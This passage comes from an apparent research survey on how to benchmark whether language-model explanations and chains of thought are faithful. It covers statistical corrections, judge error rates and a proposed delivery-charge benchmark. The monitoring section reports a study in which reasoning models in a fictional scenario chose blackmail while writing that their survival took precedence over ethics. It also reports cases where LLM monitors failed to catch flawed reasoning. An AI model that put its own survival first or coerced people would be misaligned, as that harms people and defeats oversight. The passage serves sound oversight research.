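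2. Labels should not depend on how plausible an explanation sounds, whether the answer is correct or whether a step was needed. Experts can miss a fluent false account and may judge wrong answers more harshly, while corruption tests fail true but redundant steps, such as a second proof that 30 is not prime.
3. Every case needs a manipulation check. In the edited-fact benchmark, a model's answer to the Wodehouse question contradicted the explanation labelled faithful.
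4. Faithful and unfaithful explanations should match in answer, length and style. Otherwise a metric can pass by recognising random word scores or irrelevant sentences.
5. False statements should have a separate score from omissions. BonaFide labels both simply as unfaithful.
6. Test inputs should resemble text that the model would normally read or write. The explanation cut off at "Satchel Paige profess" shows how an unnatural input can change an answer by itself.
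7. Researchers should compare metrics with trivial baselines. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, counting the steps in a chain had an AUROC of 0.575 against the expert labels, better than two measures of how the steps depended on one another (0.530 and 0.543).
8. Some cases or metrics should be held out to make gaming harder. The inflated ERASER scores show why, and Sun and colleagues offer one safeguard by evaluating on metrics that they did not train on.
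9. Results should also hold on cases that nobody constructed. When *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* told models to answer first and justify the answer afterwards, probes trained on the resulting chains did not work on the chains that experts had labelled unfaithful.

Meeting one requirement can make a benchmark seem sounder than it is. For example, Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between their win rates and how closely the highlights matched words that people had marked. This suggests that plausibility did not drive the scores, but random scores would show no correlation either.

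### Monitoring and debugging

The first requirement depends on what people will use the explanation for. Someone monitoring a model for misconduct needs text that reveals the misconduct, a property that *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) calls *monitorability*. An engineer debugging the model needs an accurate account of its mechanism.

A reason stated in a chain of thought can have little effect on the model's decision. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario that led them to blackmail someone. Their chains of thought included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers regenerated the rest of each chain 100 times from each sentence and looked at the runs in which the sentence's content never reappeared. Losing a planning step had a larger effect than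 losing a statement about survival, which barely changed the decision to blackmail.

The statement about survival is useful for monitoring, because a monitor that reads it could reasonably raise an alarm. But it is misleading for debugging, because training the model to care less about its survival might not stop it from resorting to blackmail.

A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* tested a panel of three language models on another model's analyses of security flaws in code. The panel saw the code, the chain of thought, the model's answer and a reference answer. Its ratings matched the human ratings 42% of the time, while rating every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. In one case, the panel accepted a claim that hidden null characters would overflow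 a buffer. The functions involved all stop at the first null character, so the claim was wrong, and a more faithful chain of thought would not have prevented the panel's mistake.

In the same paper's second study, a monitor correctly classified all 22 answers, 11 that a professor's supposed opinion had changed and 11 that it had not. However, a rule based only on the final answers did equally well, so the study does not show that reading the chains of thought helped. A monitoring benchmark should therefore include a monitor that cannot see the reasoning.

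The purpose also determines which errors matter most. For monitoring, an explanation that leaves out a planned deception is a serious failure, while a wrong detail about how the model did a sum is usually harmless. For debugging, that detail may matter most, a difference that a single faithfulness score hides.

### Requirements that conflict

The main conflict is between realism and certainty about which explanations are faithful. Researchers know exactly what a compiled transformer does, but it cannot explain itself. Testing a commercial model that explains its answers to everyday requests is more realistic, but the explanations cannot be labelled with certainty because nobody knows the model's true reasons.

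Macar and colleagues' study of job applications falls between these extremes. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job, and the researchers varied only the candidate's name, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Names are a normal part of a job application, and models almost never mention them as a reason.

Suppose the model offers an interview in 50 of 100 runs with one name and in 42 of 100 with another. If further runs confirm the gap, the name must have caused it, because nothing else changed. But nobody can tell which individual decisions would have been different with the other name. This design can therefore label explanations only as a group, while users usually want to know whether to trust a single one.

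Manipulation checks make a benchmark less representative because they keep the cases where the influence was easiest to detect. Pan and Pan's formula shows how this selection can raise or lower a score, so researchers should report how many cases they removed.

To match explanations closely, researchers usually have to write them. But the filler test, which did well on researcher-written explanations in the fact-checking task, fell to about chance on explanations the model wrote.

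When researchers use more natural text, they have less control over its wording. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage a model from blackmail by adding sentences of doubt or ethical concern to its chain of thought. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other chains had little effect, but those the model generated at that point in its own chain had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. This suggests that ordinary corruption tests can underestimate how much the reasoning matters. But researchers who let the model choose the words cannot easily make two explanations that differ by only one word.

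Keeping test data secret makes a benchmark harder to game, but it also keeps outsiders from checking the data. The documentation for FaithCoT-Bench once swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* found the mistake by comparing the codes with the published data, and the maintainers corrected it in July 2026. The error would have been much harder to find if the dataset had been private.

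### Answers that vary between runs

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. They argue that researchers should not treat a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness, but they offer no procedure that avoids the problem.

Random variation between runs is a serious problem for cue tests. Suppose a model chooses C in 30% of runs without a cue and 45% with one. If researchers run the question once with the cue and once without, they will record a switch to C in about 32% of tests (0.70 × 0.45). If the cue had no effect, they would still record a switch in 21% (0.70 × 0.30). About two-thirds of the recorded switches would therefore have happened without the cue.

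Young reduced this variation by setting the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, which makes results easier to reproduce. But the 41,832 runs amount to one for each model, question and version of the prompt, and a single answer does not show whether the model strongly preferred it or nearly chose another.

Repeated sampling can measure a model's preference for an answer. Macar and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 each question 100 times with a cue and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions where the cue raised the share of responses giving the cued answer by more than 10 percentage points.

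The fixed 10-point threshold is somewhat loose. If a model chose the cued option half the time in both conditions, its rate would appear to rise by more than 10 points by chance in about 7% of comparisons. If it chose that option 10% of the time, this would happen in fewer than 1%. Requiring the confidence interval for the rise to exclude zero would account for this difference, and a fresh set of runs could confirm the effect.

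Repeated runs also show what share of the cued answers the cue accounts for. Assuming the cue never turns the model away from the cued option, a cue that raises the rate of choosing that option from 30% to 45% accounts for about a third of the cued answers, and one that raises it from 5% to 90% accounts for about 94%. Labels for individual explanations are therefore much more reliable when the effect is large.

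For each of the 40 questions, the researchers then took a chain that followed the cue without mentioning it. They cut the chain after each sentence in turn, attached the opening part to the question without the cue, and sampled 100 continuations. The share of cued answers usually rose gradually as they included more of the chain. The cue had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. Such chains may have no single step that a benchmark can correctly label as the unfaithful one.

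Because a model's outputs vary, researchers cannot confidently assign a label from a single run. By sampling repeatedly, they can still measure how much a cue matters and how often the model mentions it, but they cannot determine whether the cue decided a particular answer that the model might have given anyway.

More runs do not replace more questions. Answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a formula from survey sampling that measures the effect:

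design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of answers per question and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 20 questions, 10 answers to each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 200 answers carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions could more than triple the standard error. The simplest way to handle repeated answers is to average them by question and calculate the uncertainty from those averages.

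### Margins of error and imperfect judges

Even with one result per question, small benchmarks leave a lot of uncertainty. The filler test had a diagnosticity of 0.585 for Gemma 2 9B on the 200 multi-hop pairs. If the pairs are independent and few are ties, the 95% confidence interval is

0.585 ± 1.96 × √(0.585 × 0.415 ÷ 200)

or about 0.52 to 0.65. The test probably did better than guessing, but the data do not show whether it is barely useful or moderately good.

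Testing many metrics also raises the chance that a useless one will appear to work. If ten useless metrics each have a 5% chance of a false positive, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes corrections for multiple comparisons and a calculator for the number of questions needed.

Benchmarks that use a language model as a judge have another source of error. *Sensitivity* is another name for recall, and *specificity* is the share of faithful explanations that the judge does not flag. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

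true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 40% of explanations as unfaithful, the estimated true rate of unfaithfulness is (0.4 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or about 43%. In a set of 1,000 explanations, 430 of them unfaithful, the judge would flag 344 of the unfaithful ones and 57 of the other 570, about 40% in total.

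The judge's sensitivity and specificity are estimates, usually from a smaller set of cases that people have labelled. Suppose researchers use 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful explanations to estimate them, and the judge then reads 1,000 others. Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of about 34% to 51%. Treating the estimates as exact would give too narrow an interval, about 39% to 47%.

The correction becomes unstable when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The judge that looked for cue acknowledgements in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* had a sensitivity of 0.31 and a specificity of 0.89, so the correction divides by about 0.2. An error of one percentage point in the judge's reported rate would become an error of about five points in the corrected rate.

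That judge's error rates also cannot have been the same for every cue. With the metadata cue, it flagged an acknowledgement in only 0.4% of the cases where Gemma 3 4B switched its answer. At a specificity of 0.89, it would have wrongly flagged about 11% of the cases that had no acknowledgement. Correcting the 0.4% figure using the same error rates would give an impossible acknowledgement rate of about −50%.

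A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it evaluates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that applying the same correction to two models could rank them in the wrong order with high confidence. Suppose a judge that looks for acknowledgements of a cue has a specificity of 0.9 for both models, but a sensitivity of 0.8 for model A and 0.6 for model B, whose wording is less direct. A actually acknowledges the cue in 50% of cases and B in 55%. Correcting both results with A's error rates would give estimates of 50% for A and 39% for B. Researchers who compare models should therefore check the judge against human labels for each model.

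### How the main benchmarks compare

The table grades seven benchmarks on the requirements that depend on how researchers built the cases. It leaves out baselines and held-out data because others can add them later. A dash means the requirement does not apply.

| Benchmark | Clear claim | Independent labels | Manipulation check | Matched explanations | Falsehoods and omissions separated | Natural inputs | Unplanted reasons |
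|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER | Partly | No | – | – | No | No | Yes |
| Planted shortcuts | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | No | Partly | No |
| Cue test (Young) | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | No | Partly | Partly |
| NSG | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| FaithCoT-Bench | Partly | No | – | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Causal Diagnosticity | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
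| BonaFide | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |

Some of these grades are debatable. BonaFide gets a "yes" for its manipulation check because each answer on its hint tasks must match a particular wrong hint, although a few may match by chance. The cue test gets "partly" because an accidental switch is more likely with only four options. Causal Diagnosticity separates falsehoods from omissions only in the sense that it tests no omissions. NSG gets "partly" for independent labels because a simulator that shares the model's tendencies can predict well even when the explanation is uninformative.

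The table shows the conflict between certainty and realism. All four benchmarks with independent labels rely at least partly on planted reasons, and the three that use unplanted reasons do not have fully independent labels.

### A small benchmark that meets most requirements

A new benchmark could avoid many of these problems by testing a narrow claim, such as which of two documents the model's answer depended on. For example, each prompt could contain a price list and an email that both give the delivery charge as £3 per kilogram plus £2. The model must calculate the cost of sending a 4 kg parcel, which is £14.

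Researchers can find out which document the model uses by changing them one at a time:

| Version | Answer if the model uses the price list | Answer if it uses the email |
|---|---|---|
| Original | £14 | £14 |
| Price list changed to £4 per kilogram | £18 | £14 |
| Email changed to £4 per kilogram | £14 | £18 |
| Unimportant wording changed | £14 | £14 |

A program can generate the names, weights and prices and calculate the right answers. Pan and Pan do this for arithmetic, logic and network problems, and include placebo edits like the one in the last row.

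The model answers each version 20 times. A case counts as relying on the price list if changing the list produces the new answer in at least 18 of the 20 runs, and each of the other two changes alters the answer in at most 2. The 95% interval is about 70% to 97% for 18 out of 20 and about 3% to 30% for 2 out of 20, so the cut-offs are well separated. The researchers use the same rule to find cases that rely on the email, and keep equal numbers of both kinds.

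Each case has two explanations that researchers have written:

- "The price list gives £3 per kilogram plus £2, so the cost is £14."
- "The email gives £3 per kilogram plus £2, so the cost is £14."

The two explanations give the same answer, are nearly the same in length and wording, and are both plausible, so a judge that reads only their text should do no better than chance. A metric passes if it gives the higher score to the explanation that names the right document.

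The model also explains its answer in its own words. Researchers then record whether it names the right document, the wrong one, both or neither. Naming only the wrong document counts as a false statement, and naming neither counts as an omission.

About 200 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a metric with a true diagnosticity of 0.60. Testing ten metrics with a strict correction for multiple comparisons raises this to about 330, so 400 would be a reasonable target. Detecting a diagnosticity of 0.55 would take about 780 pairs, even for one metric. If two-thirds of 600 candidate questions pass the manipulation check, finding 400 cases would take 48,000 short runs per model. Young used a similar number for 12 models, so this is affordable for a small model but may not be for a frontier one.

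The baselines should include the length of each explanation, a classifier that reads only the text, and the model's confidence in the answer £14 after it reads each explanation intact. The researchers could keep a third of the topics, such as opening hours or train times, private to discourage gaming. They should publish some cases from each private topic so that outsiders can check the labels.

The researchers should report each metric's wins, ties and losses, along with confidence intervals, the number of rejected cases and any judge's error rates for each model. They could also use the reporting format proposed in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, which marks each link in an argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. Here, the edits would support the link between the document and the answer, but the link between the written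 reasoning and the answer would remain an assumption unless the researchers tested it separately.

This design's labels are less certain for the original prompt than for the changed ones. The original documents agree, but changing one makes them disagree. The model may use both when they agree and choose between them only when they conflict. Metrics that work by editing the prompt would also have an unfair advantage, because the labels come from much the same procedure. These metrics' results should therefore appear separately.

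Delivery charges are also very different from the cases that worry overseers. If a metric passes, researchers could test it again on job applications, changing only the applicant's name and measuring the effect over many runs. Neither test would show how the model did its arithmetic, so an engineer trying to fix a calculation error would still need a benchmark with a known mechanism.
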